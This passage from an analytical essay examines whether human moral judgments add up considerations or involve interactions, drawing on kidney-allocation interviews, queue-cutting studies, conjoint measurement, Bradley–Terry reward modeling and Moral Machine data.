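One consideration can also fail to make up for another when people choose between options. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee set its rules, and chose one patient from each of three pairs. The descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

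Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other nonlinear way. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Several counted time on the waiting list only if it had reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Two would give lower priority to older patients only if they were much older than the others.

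Some participants made the weight of one feature depend on another. Two said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the children were too. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the third pair's patients were more alike in other ways.

One participant, whom Keswani and colleagues call P4, ranked the features. The years of life gained came first, and P4 looked at dependents only if the years were close. This sounds like an ordinary ranking, but it can produce choices that no score can represent. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and consider three invented patients:

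| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 14 | 1 |
| Carl | 18 | 0 |

Ann and Ben would gain a similar number of years, so Ann is chosen because she has one more dependent. Ben is chosen over Carl for the same reason. But Carl would gain eight years more than Ann, so Carl is chosen over Ann. To match these choices, a scoring rule would have to give Ann more points than Ben, Ben more than Carl, and Carl more than Ann, which is impossible whether the rule adds, multiplies or does anything else. The interviews couldn't show whether anyone's choices go in a circle like this, because each participant saw only three pairs.

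Other participants came much closer to adding. Four gave each patient points in difficult cases. One of them counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then said that dependents and years of life mattered more. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said they had come closest to weighting the features and comparing the totals, though they could say only which weights were larger.

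It is hard to know how far to trust these descriptions, because people can misremember how they decided or make their reasoning sound neater afterwards. Keswani and colleagues also noticed that many participants confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. People in earlier research had found the second and third pairs difficult and had often answered them differently on different occasions. Somebody who normally weighs everything may rely on a single feature when the choice is hard. The interviews are better evidence that people find such rules reasonable than that they follow them consistently.

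### When it is acceptable to jump a queue

A moral rule might work like a threshold, so that breaking it makes an act wrong whatever the benefits. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the familiar rule that people should wait their turn. They wrote 25 stories set in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom, and analyzed answers from 301 people, each of whom read the stories from one setting and said whether it was acceptable to skip the line. The customers in the stories include one who has dropped a spoon and needs another, one who wants to buy a soda, and a diabetic who urgently needs sugar.

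If everybody followed the rule "never cut in line", nobody would accept any of these exceptions. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule that lets people cut only if they don't want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. That rule would divide the stories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Instead, the share of people who said cutting was acceptable varied gradually from story to story. Awad and colleagues conclude that people were not using a simple rule.

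This does not follow for individuals. Each participant could answer only yes or no, so gradual differences between stories appear only in the group's combined answers. Suppose everyone follows the rule about the main service, but 70% think the deli's main service is selling food and 30% think it is anything the cashier does. Then 70% will let the customer ask for a spoon, even though everyone applied a strict rule. Awad and colleagues accept that people may interpret the main service differently. To test the conclusion, a researcher would have to check whether each person's answers fit some strict rule.

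Participants also rated how cutting would affect the person who did it, various people in the line, and everybody in the line combined, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut. Their answers about everyone cutting correlated most strongly with whether they found the act acceptable. Letting one customer buy a soda first delays the others by perhaps half a minute, but if every customer who wanted a soda cut in, the line might hardly move. So a small harm may count heavily if many people have the same excuse. The correlation alone doesn't prove that people reason this way, because people who already disapprove of an act may also expect worse results if it spreads.

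Awad and colleagues represent such judgments by building on conditional preference networks, a method from computer science. These networks list preferences that hold under stated conditions, such as red wine rather than white if there is meat, and need no weights. They give the example of John, who never lets anybody cut in front of him at an airport. Elsewhere, he lets people in if he is on time and refuses if he is late. Whether John is late therefore affects his decision in a deli but not at an airport.

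### Which of these rules are sums

Some of the kidney rules sound incompatible with adding but are not. Take somebody who gives a patient 1 point for each year of life gained and 10 points for having any dependents at all:

| | 5 years gained | 15 years gained |
|---|---|---|
| No dependents | 5 | 15 |
| One dependent | 15 | 25 |
| Three dependents | 15 | 25 |

No fixed number of points per dependent can reproduce the table, because one dependent would have to be worth 10 points and three dependents would also have to be worth 10. But the problem disappears if the number of dependents is replaced by a feature that is 1 for a patient with dependents and 0 for anyone else. The score is then

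$$J = (\text{years gained}) + 10 \times (\text{has dependents}).$$

Ten more years add 10 points in every row, so this is an ordinary additive rule. The same method works for someone who ignores waiting time below five years. If a threshold concerns only one feature, a designer can build it into that feature's scale and then add the scores.

A veto can also be written as a sum if the other considerations have limits. Suppose a committee refuses a kidney to anybody who would gain less than a year of life. If a patient's other features are worth at most 100 points, a 1,000-point penalty for gaining less than a year ensures that such a patient loses to anybody who would gain more. A wrong that nothing can offset can be represented in the same way. But if each life saved is worth a fixed number of points and the number of lives is unlimited, saving enough lives will outweigh any finite penalty.

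Making the penalty infinite causes problems when people are uncertain. Every criminal conviction carries some risk of punishing an innocent person, so an infinite penalty would rule out all of them. A defender of Anscombe's view might instead forbid a conviction only if the chance of innocence is above 5%. Suppose a court convicts two unconnected defendants, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 7.8%. The rule therefore allows both convictions if the court considers them separately but forbids them if it considers them as one decision.

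A rule of the form "ignore this unless that" is different. Suppose somebody counts a patient's children only if the patient is young:

| | No children | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Patient aged 65 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the score is $f(\text{age}) + g(\text{children})$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions. Younger patients score higher if they have children, so $g(\text{yes})$ must be greater than $g(\text{no})$. Older patients score the same either way, so $g(\text{yes})$ must equal $g(\text{no})$. These can't both be true, so transforming each feature separately can't make the score additive. A designer would need a combined feature for young patients with children, like the product of intention and harm in the coffee case.

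This contradiction does not depend on the particular numbers. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order will leave the two older patients tied and the two younger ones apart. But the argument requires an exact tie. If children count even slightly for an older patient, a sum can rank all four patients in the same order, and only the sizes of the differences can show that the person is not adding.

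## Does an interaction lie in the judgment or in the rating scale?

Most of the interactions described so far depend on the distances between ratings, and ratings are a better guide to order than to distance. If a colleague gives the man with the coffee 6 points of blame for one spill and 8 for another, she almost certainly blames him more for the second. But the step from 6 to 8 may reflect a larger increase in blame than the step from 2 to 4, perhaps because she is reluctant to use the top of the scale. Non-parallel lines can therefore mean either that people don't add, or that they do add but turn the sum into a rating unevenly.

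Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. A driver with 100 kilometers to go saves 30 minutes by driving at 50 km/h instead of 40, but only about 14 minutes by driving at 70 instead of 60. Both increases are 10 km/h, so there is no interaction when the change is measured as speed, but a large one when it is measured as travel time.

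### What a change of scale can remove

An order-preserving rescaling replaces each rating with another number but keeps higher ratings higher and equal ratings equal. The logarithm is one example, and it turns a product of positive numbers into a sum:

$$\log(s_1 \times s_2) = \log s_1 + \log s_2.$$

Suppose somebody multiplies, and an accident is worth 1, a deliberate act 8, the smudged notes 2 and the dead laptop 6:

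| | Smudged notes | Dead laptop | Effect of the larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, product | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Deliberate, product | 16 | 48 | +32 |
| Accident, logarithm | 0.69 | 1.79 | +1.10 |
| Deliberate, logarithm | 2.77 | 3.87 | +1.10 |

If this person's ratings followed the logarithm of the blame they felt, the lines would be parallel, and an experimenter would conclude that the person adds the moral considerations.

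Any two-by-two table in which each consideration always changes blame in the same direction can also be made additive without changing the order of the cases. If intent and greater harm both increase blame, the accident with the small harm gets the least blame and the deliberate act with the large harm gets the most. In the new table, the lowest case gets 0, the two middle cases get 1 and 2 in their original order (or 1 each if they tie), and the highest case gets the sum of the middle two. This works even for ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 100, so the order of the ratings in such a table can't by itself rule out adding.

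Parallel lines can also depend on the rating scale. In the additive ratings 2, 6, 10 and 14, the laptop adds 4 points whether the act was accidental or deliberate. Squaring those ratings gives 4, 36, 100 and 196, so the laptop adds 32 points after an accident and 96 after a deliberate act.

A change of scale that preserves order can't remove a crossover. If a more expensive present looks better from a friend and worse from a builder, it still does on the new scale. Rescaling also can't remove an effect that disappears completely in one row, as with the kidney patients whose children counted only if the patient was young. For instance, taking logarithms doesn't help if an accident is worth 0, because 0 has no logarithm.

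Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, sorted interactions in this way to warn memory researchers. These researchers often measured the share of items people recalled and concluded that people forget faster in one condition than in another. The same percentages could mean that people forget faster, equally fast or more slowly in that condition, depending on how stored information translates into correct answers.

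Knowing the rough shape of a rating scale can help rule out some explanations of an interaction. If each further unit of blame adds fewer points near the top of the scale, high ratings are squeezed together, which can't explain differences that grow as blame rises. Cushman's welding stories show such a pattern, because Jenny's belief that she would burn her partner made more difference to blame when she caused the burn. Squeezing at the bottom of the scale could explain this pattern, if people have no way to express differences between cases that deserve very little blame.

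Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that when a consideration seems to have no effect in one row, a non-significant result isn't enough to rule out rescaling. A researcher has to establish that the effect is exactly zero. They call interactions with this pattern "borderline nonremovable". In the 2008 volume of a journal on aging, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions and classified only four as clearly nonremovable. They also showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognized that a change of scale could remove one of the interactions.

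### Testing a table by order alone

Larger tables allow stricter tests. Mathematical psychologists developed the theory of additive conjoint measurement from the 1960s on. It gives two main conditions for an order-preserving rescaling to turn each entry in a table into the sum of a row value and a column value.

The first is independence, which requires the levels of one consideration to come in the same order at every level of the other. A crossover violates this, and so does an effect that disappears in one row.

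The second, double cancellation, needs at least three levels of each consideration. Roughly, if one step in intention outweighs one step in harm, and another step in intention outweighs another step in harm, then the two steps in intention together must outweigh the two steps in harm. This table uses numbers from Loftus, presented here as ratings of blame out of 100:

| | Smudged notes | Cracked screen | Dead laptop |
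|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Carelessness | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Deliberate act | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The ratings rise along every row and down every column, so the table satisfies independence. Now write $I_1, I_2, I_3$ for the contributions of the three intentions and $H_1, H_2, H_3$ for those of the three harms. Deliberately cracking the screen (70) is worse than carelessly ruining the laptop (65), and carelessly smudging the notes (45) is worse than accidentally cracking the screen (35). If people add, then

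$$I_3 + H_2 > I_2 + H_3 \quad\text{and}\quad I_2 + H_1 > I_1 + H_2.$$

Adding the two inequalities and canceling $I_2$ and $H_2$, which appear on both sides, gives

$$I_3 + H_1 > I_1 + H_3.$$

Deliberately smudging the notes should therefore be rated worse than accidentally ruining the laptop, but smudging the notes is rated 50 and ruining the laptop 55. No rescaling can make this table additive, even though no lines cross when the ratings are plotted.

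If the laptop accident were rated 40 instead of 55, the table would pass. Adding contributions of 0, 4 and 6 for the intentions to 0, 2 and 3 for the harms would then put all nine cases in the right order.

A single test of this kind can depend on a small difference, such as 50 versus 55, which might be noise. But a design with five levels of each consideration contains 100 three-by-three tables to test, and a failure in any of them rules out adding if it isn't noise. Passing every test doesn't establish adding, because a product of positive numbers also passes them all.

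### Asking people to judge differences

Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, found a way to learn about distances without trusting the rating scale. He first asked 300 students how much they would like a person with two given traits. Each trait made more difference when the other was likable, and almost nine in ten students showed this pattern individually. A computer program then searched for the order-preserving rescaling that came closest to making the ratings additive. That rescaling cut the interaction from 5.0% of the variance to 0.4%.

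David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky argued in 1971 that researchers should attribute an interaction to the rating scale if rescaling can remove it. Birnbaum objected that this assumes the additive rule and then corrects the data to fit it. He had participants answer in other ways, such as marking a line or choosing an equally likable pair of traits from a list, and the interaction kept the same form.

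He then asked 90 students to judge how much more they would like one person than another when each person had a single trait. The plotted lines of their ratings were nearly parallel, as expected if people subtract one value from the other and use the scale evenly. Any rescaling that made the lines for combined traits parallel would have made these lines less parallel.

In the last experiment, 195 students judged the difference between two people, each described by two traits. If people add, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" improves their impression of an understanding person as much as their impression of an obnoxious one. The students used a scale on which 5 meant no difference and 9 the greatest difference in favor of the second person. When both people were understanding, they rated the advantage of the loyal one over the malicious one at 7.58. When both were obnoxious, they rated it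 at 6.37. Adding requires these ratings to be equal, and no order-preserving rescaling can make them equal. Across four comparisons of this kind, the ratings of 170 students differed in the direction of the original interaction, and those of only 12 differed in the opposite direction.

This test assumes that people compare two impressions by subtracting. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) note that the order of the judgments alone can distinguish differences from ratios, because 7/5 is less than 2/1 but 7 − 5 is more than 2 − 1. The additive rule would still fail here if the students were judging ratios. If the values are positive, making both people more understanding brings the ratio of their totals closer to 1, so the students should have seen a smaller difference between them, but they saw a larger one.

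People could still be adding if they use one set of values to combine traits and another to compare people. That is possible, but it gives up the simple idea that "loyal" has the same value for a person in every task.

The students judged how much they would like somebody, not how much blame someone deserved, although many of the traits (honest, cruel, deceitful) are moral. The method would suit the coffee case well. An experimenter could ask whether the difference in blame between ruining the laptop and smudging the notes is greater when the man did it on purpose.

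Birnbaum also found a few crossovers. Students liked an aggressive honest person more than a hesitant honest one, but a hesitant rude person more than an aggressive rude one. Self-confidence usually made a person more likable but made a malicious person less likable. Birnbaum suggests that some traits act like adverbs, since a self-confident malicious person seems more likely to act on the malice.

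His results also suggest that rating scales can hide interactions. In the first experiment, the lines for traits that were not unlikable looked nearly parallel, but the values he derived from the judged differences still spread apart for two of the three sets of traits. So Cushman's finding that intention and outcome contribute almost additively to blame also depends on how people use the scale.

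### Which findings pass the strict test

The table applies the order test to some of the main departures from adding described in earlier sections. "Yes" means no order-preserving rescaling of the ratings could make the result fit a sum of the considerations named.

| Finding | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A good deed followed by a harm brings more blame than the reverse (Johnson and Ahn) | Yes | The same deeds must have the same sum. |
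| A medium thought about risk raises light sentences and lowers heavy ones (Hommers and colleagues) | Yes | This is a crossover. |
| Soldiers' or civilians' willingness changes the best way to end a war (Guzmán and colleagues) | Yes | A fixed bonus for every option can't change which is best. |
| Personal force matters mainly when a death is intended (Greene and colleagues) | Borderline | Force had no clear effect on deaths that were side effects. |
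| Loyalty earns a liar no credit if his wife falls ill (Dubljević and colleagues) | Borderline | The ratings were near the bottom of the scale. |
| Belief matters more to blame when the agent caused the harm (Cushman) | No | Both considerations always raised blame. |
| A second misdeed matters less beside a very bad one (Birnbaum) | Not established | Each misdeed made the pair worse, though his scale checks support the interaction. |

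The second finding counts against adding but not against averaging. An additivist can still answer the first and third findings by redescribing the considerations. The interaction between force and intention would be a crossover if force made side-effect deaths more acceptable, but that effect wasn't significant.

### How the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale

The same problem arises with reward models, because developers usually know which of two responses people chose but not the distance between them. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies that distance by assuming that the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. So whether a fitted reward contains an interaction depends on whether that formula is right.

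*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about the people who compare responses. Each person's estimate of a response's value differs somewhat from its true value, and the difference between the errors for two responses follows a logistic distribution. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumes a normal distribution instead. The two curves look much alike, but the choice between them can change whether considerations appear to add.

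Take four responses to the user who wants to tell a colleague about the ruined laptop. Each advises either owning up or blaming the cleaner, in either a brusque or a warm tone. Suppose people compare the other three with the brusque response that blames the cleaner:

| Response | Share who prefer it | Bradley–Terry score | Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the cleaner, brusque | (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
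| Blame the cleaner, warm | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Own up, brusque | 95.3% | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Own up, warm | 98.2% | 4.00 | 2.10 |

The Bradley–Terry and Gaussian formulas score the same choices differently. In the Bradley–Terry scores, warmth adds 1 point whether the advice is good or bad, so honesty and warmth are additive. In the Gaussian scores, warmth adds 0.62 points to bad advice but only 0.43 to good advice, which is an interaction.

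A fourth comparison, between the two responses that advise owning up, could help decide. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the warm one, while the Gaussian formula predicts 67%. This comparison works like Birnbaum's judged differences. If 88% preferred the warm response here, against 73% when both responses blamed the cleaner, warmth would have to add more to the score of an honest response than to that of a dishonest one, under any formula that uses the same rising curve to link score differences to choices.

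Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this idea to avoid assuming a formula for the curve. If the curve is unknown, choices determine the differences between scores only up to an order-preserving rescaling. But response A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. With at least three sufficiently varied responses to a prompt, this requirement leaves only the unit of measurement undetermined.

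Even that requires the same curve for all pairs. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may miss an important difference because it takes effort to notice, so a near-even split can hide a large difference in value. In the example, 88% and 73% could then both come from the same value of warmth if people noticed the warmth more easily in one pair than in the other. Choices alone can't separate the value of a difference from the attention people paid to it.

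Scores can fit the formula exactly for three responses only if the log-odds of $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ sum to zero. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$ and $A$ to $C$ 60% of the time, and $B$ to $C$ 88% of the time. The log-odds are then about 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which sum to 2. Xing shows that fitting the formula to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks $B$ above $A$, although $A$ beats both $B$ and $C$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar failure with four responses in two groups, where the preference log-odds favor one group overall but the fitted scores are higher on average for the other.

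In real data the misfit may be small. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the pattern, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. This difference was enough to reject the formula (p = 0.008), but the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Some of the misfit may come from pooling votes across many people and prompts, and not from any one person's judgments.

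A developer can also ask people how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everybody prefers a response without an obvious spelling error and prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. They therefore asked what people would pay for the better response, in more than 25,000 comparisons. The answers clustered more tightly than a logistic distribution would, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence against the Bradley–Terry assumption. But the amounts come from many different pairs, so their distribution also depends on how much the responses differed in quality. Asking what people would pay for warmth in honest advice and in dishonest advice would be more informative.

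The scale doesn't matter when a developer only picks the best of several responses, since, as Sun and colleagues argue, any order-preserving transformation of the true reward picks the same one. It does matter in training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two responses that people prefer to a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Under a common training setup, training on raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten. Training on the logarithms of the preference probabilities multiplies it by only 1.01.

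The scale also determines what a sum of several rewards means. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, so the second response's greater harmlessness fully offsets its lower helpfulness. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. Wang and colleagues interpret the product as the chance that a response is good in both respects, if people judge the two independently.

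## How much does an additive model lose in prediction?

Birnbaum's weighted sums predicted the ratings of paired misdeeds with correlations of about .95, although 85 of 100 students individually showed an interaction that the sums left out. Additive models often predict judgments very well even where an experiment has shown that people do not add, so a developer who only wants good predictions may wonder whether the interactions are worth modeling.

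### Why the wrong rule can fit well

Suppose the colleague in the coffee case multiplies, and puts the value of an accident at zero. The table compares her judgments with those of the additive model that comes closest to them:

| Story | Her blame | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, smudged notes | 0 | −8 |
| Accident, dead laptop | 0 | 8 |
| Deliberate, smudged notes | 16 | 24 |
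| Deliberate, dead laptop | 48 | 40 |

The correlation between the two columns is .91. The model also ranks the stories as she does, except that it gives different scores to the two accidents, which she judges equally. But it predicts some blame for accidentally ruining a laptop, when she doesn't blame the man at all, and it predicts credit for accidentally smudging some notes.

The additive model fits well because neither intent nor greater harm ever lowers the blame she assigns. Each has a large average effect, which a sum can capture. These average effects account for 83% of the variance in her judgments, and the interaction accounts for the other 17%. If the stories also varied in a factor whose effect was additive, such as whether the man apologized, the interaction's share would be smaller and the correlation higher.

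Psychologists who studied expert judgment knew about this decades ago. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that linear models with random weights predicted outcomes better than human judges did. *Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974) reviewed the many uses of linear models for decisions based on several measurable inputs. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explained that linear models work well when a higher value on each input goes with a higher outcome, whatever the other inputs are. This condition allows one consideration to scale the effect of another, but not to reverse it. People still have to choose the inputs that matter and know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome.

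The exact weights often make little difference either. Dawes describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the professors' ratings. A model with fitted weights reached .38 on new cases, and a model that weighted the three inputs equally reached .48. Even if four unrelated considerations vary equally and have true weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a sum with equal weights correlates .91 with the correct sum. A model's high correlation with a person's judgments is therefore weak evidence about the person's weights, as well as about the rule they use to combine considerations. Dawes calls a linear model "paramorphic" if it reproduces a judge's answers without describing how the judge reaches them.

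### Correlation as a test of rules

When two rival rules are fitted to the same data, the wrong one can have the higher correlation, even if the data contain no errors. *The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) showed this with two invented sets of data. Researchers were choosing between rules this way around 1970. One found that a multiplicative model fit better than a linear one for 32 of 37 people who ranked jobs, and another found that the linear model fit better for all 29 clinicians who tried to diagnose patients from a personality test.

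In the first set, a clinician rates how neurotic a patient is from two test scores. The first score, $x_1$, runs from 1 to 8 and the second, $x_2$, from 1 to 3. The rating is

$$Y = 30 + (x_1 - 6)(4 - x_2).$$

This is a product with a crossover where the first score is 6, so no additive rule can produce it. Yet the linear model correlates .930 with the ratings, compared with .899 for the usual multiplicative model. The multiplicative model does worse because its product is zero where a test score is zero, whereas the actual product is zero where the first score is 6.

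In the second set, the ratings are perfectly additive, but the multiplicative model fits them better. Each doubling of an input adds one point to the rating, as might happen if people judged jobs by income. The linear model, which counts every extra dollar the same, correlates .933 with the ratings, while the multiplicative model correlates .998. Graphing the ratings immediately shows which set is additive, because the lines cross in the first set and are parallel in the second.

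Birnbaum adds that correlations are even less reliable without a factorial design, since the choice of cases can make either rule look better than it is. In the coffee stories, for example, if nobody asks the colleague about the deliberate destruction of a laptop, an additive model can reproduce her other three judgments (0, 0 and 16) exactly. It will then predict 16 points of blame for the missing story, but she would give 48.

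### Millions of choices about driverless cars

With enough data, a researcher can let a flexible model look for interactions that nobody thought of. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, did this with 12.5 million choices from the Moral Machine, all of them about an empty car that had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In their simple models, the value of saving a group is a sum:

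$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m.$$

The first part of a group's value is the sum of the worth $u_i$ of each character in the group, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. The second part adds penalties, one if the car has to swerve to save the group and one if the group is crossing illegally. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two groups' values into the probability of each choice.

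They compared these sums with a neural network that received the same facts and could combine them in any way. In a longer study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), they repeated the comparison with 15.2 million choices and tested the models on dilemmas that were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person saved the group that the model favored:

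| Model | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every character has the same worth | 57.1% | |
| One worth for humans, one for animals | 63.0% | |
| A separate worth for each of 20 characters | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, with six features for the type of dilemma | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| The same, with further features and their combinations | | 76.8% |
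| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

The plain sum with two penalties comes within about one percentage point of the network's accuracy. Guessing would be right half the time, so the sum achieves roughly 96% of the network's improvement over guessing. When trained on fewer than about 100,000 choices, the network predicted less accurately than the simple models.

Yet some of the errors behind that one point are large. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The additive model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. The network predicted 80%. In the additive model, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in worth between a woman and a cat, but people seem to care much less about traffic law when choosing between a human and an animal.

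Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals, and five more for the other contrasts in the experiment, such as old against young. The revised model is still a weighted sum, but it no longer scores each group separately, because whether a group gets the bonus for being human depends on who is in the other group. The reward head of a language model scores one response at a time, so it could not use this kind of feature directly.

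A standard statistical search would probably have missed these features. Agrawal and colleagues also started with a model of more than 1,500 features, including combinations of two or three facts, and repeatedly dropped those that made no clear difference. The resulting model reached only 75.9%. To recognize that one side is all human and the other all animal, a model has to check every kind of character at once, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as at least a twenty-way interaction. So larger interactions may exist even when a search through combinations of two or three facts finds little.

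### Telling a missed interaction from noise

The obvious way to improve a model is to look at its worst predictions. With millions of choices this works badly, because the worst predictions are often accidents in the data. If $y$ is the observed share of people who made a choice, $f$ the share that would make it in an unlimited sample, and $g$ the model's prediction, then the average squared error is

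$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Only the first term on the right can be reduced by a better model.

The simple model's largest error in the 2020 study was on a dilemma in which a car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 very similar dilemmas. The 99.4% figure is almost certainly a data error, and neither the simple model nor the network predicted anything close to it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers, and looked for groups of dilemmas in which the two models disagreed.

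Noise also limits how accurate any model can be. If 70% of people would save the girl in some dilemma, a model that knows only the dilemma can't be right more than 70% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues put the ceiling for the whole dataset at 80.4%, by predicting for each dilemma whatever most people in the data had chosen. That figure is too high, because it uses the same answers to make the predictions and to check them. If people are evenly split on a dilemma and only three of them answer it, the majority choice will match 75% of those answers on average, though nobody could predict a fourth person's answer better than half the time. The true ceiling is lower by an amount that depends on how many people answered each dilemma, so interactions that even the network missed could add less than the 3.6 points between its accuracy and 80.4%.

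### Three patterns put to the test

Anyone who searches a large dataset for departures from a model will always find some, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the ones they found in new experiments. They recruited 2,086 people online and registered their predictions in advance.

The first pattern was that the extra protection humans receive against animals in the Moral Machine data did not seem to extend to criminals. In the experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving one of four humans. They saved the criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. This result alone is compatible with adding, since a criminal could simply have a low worth. The evidence for an interaction comes from the larger Moral Machine dataset, where the model already included a separate worth for criminals and still needed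 a correction when they faced animals.

The second pattern is a cleaner test. If an adult man is added to each side of a choice between a boy and an old man, an additive model predicts no change, because the two adults cancel. In the Moral Machine data, when the boy was crossing legally in front of the car, 88% of people saved his side with or without the adults. When he was crossing illegally, 64% saved his side without the adults, but only 52% did with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult.

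The experiment supports this less clearly than the paper claims. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed no significant one. But the figures in the supplement run in the opposite direction from the original data. For the same dilemma, the supplement lists 71% with the adult and 64% without. Swapped column headings would explain this. If the headings are right, people still departed from adding, but not for the reason the paper proposes.

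The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so people couldn't tell who was breaking the law. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, 55% saved her, which was not significantly different from the 50% midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man, only 14% saved him, well below the midpoint of 25%. People seem to have given the woman, but not the man, the benefit of the doubt. The same happened with athletes and large people. All eight predictions held.

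The scale could explain part of that shortfall, because the midpoint between two percentages is not the midpoint between two Bradley–Terry scores. But it could explain all of it only if the rates for the man were about 47% when he crossed legally and 3% when he crossed illegally.

### Fitting one person at a time

All these models describe a crowd, which can show an interaction that none of its members has. Suppose half the visitors care only about age, and save the younger group 90% of the time. The other half care only about the law. They save whoever is crossing legally 90% of the time, and choose at random if there is no signal. Each visitor's choices fit an additive rule. The crowd as a whole saves the young 90% of the time when the young are crossing legally and the old illegally, and 50% of the time when the signals are reversed. An additive model that matches those two figures predicts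 75% when there is no signal, but the actual figure is 70%. With millions of choices, a difference of 5 points would be highly significant.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoided this problem by fitting a separate model to each person. They used four sets of choices: between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between groups in the Moral Machine, and between responses from language models. For each person they compared a plain weighted sum with one that also had a squared term for every feature. They tested both on choices that they had held back:

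| Choices between | Choices per person | Features | Plain sum | With squared terms | People helped by squared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 5 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
| Recipients of food | 45 | 7 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Moral Machine groups | 69 | 20 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 200 |
| Language model responses | 57 | 15 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |

A squared term lets the tenth year on a waiting list count for more or less than the first, but it does not let one feature change the effect of another. The improvement for kidneys is therefore evidence that individual features have curved or threshold effects, like the ones people described to Keswani and colleagues, and the improved model is still additive. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried products of pairs of features, but only for the Moral Machine, where accuracy fell to 58.1%.

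That fall is very weak evidence about how people combine moral considerations. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so the model had at least 210 weights to estimate from about 69 choices. With so few choices per weight, a model will overfit, adjusting to accidents in the choices it has seen and predicting new ones badly. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 to 20 observations per input before its fitted weights beat equal weights. The kidney data have 96 choices for each weight in the plain sum, while the Moral Machine data have between three and four.

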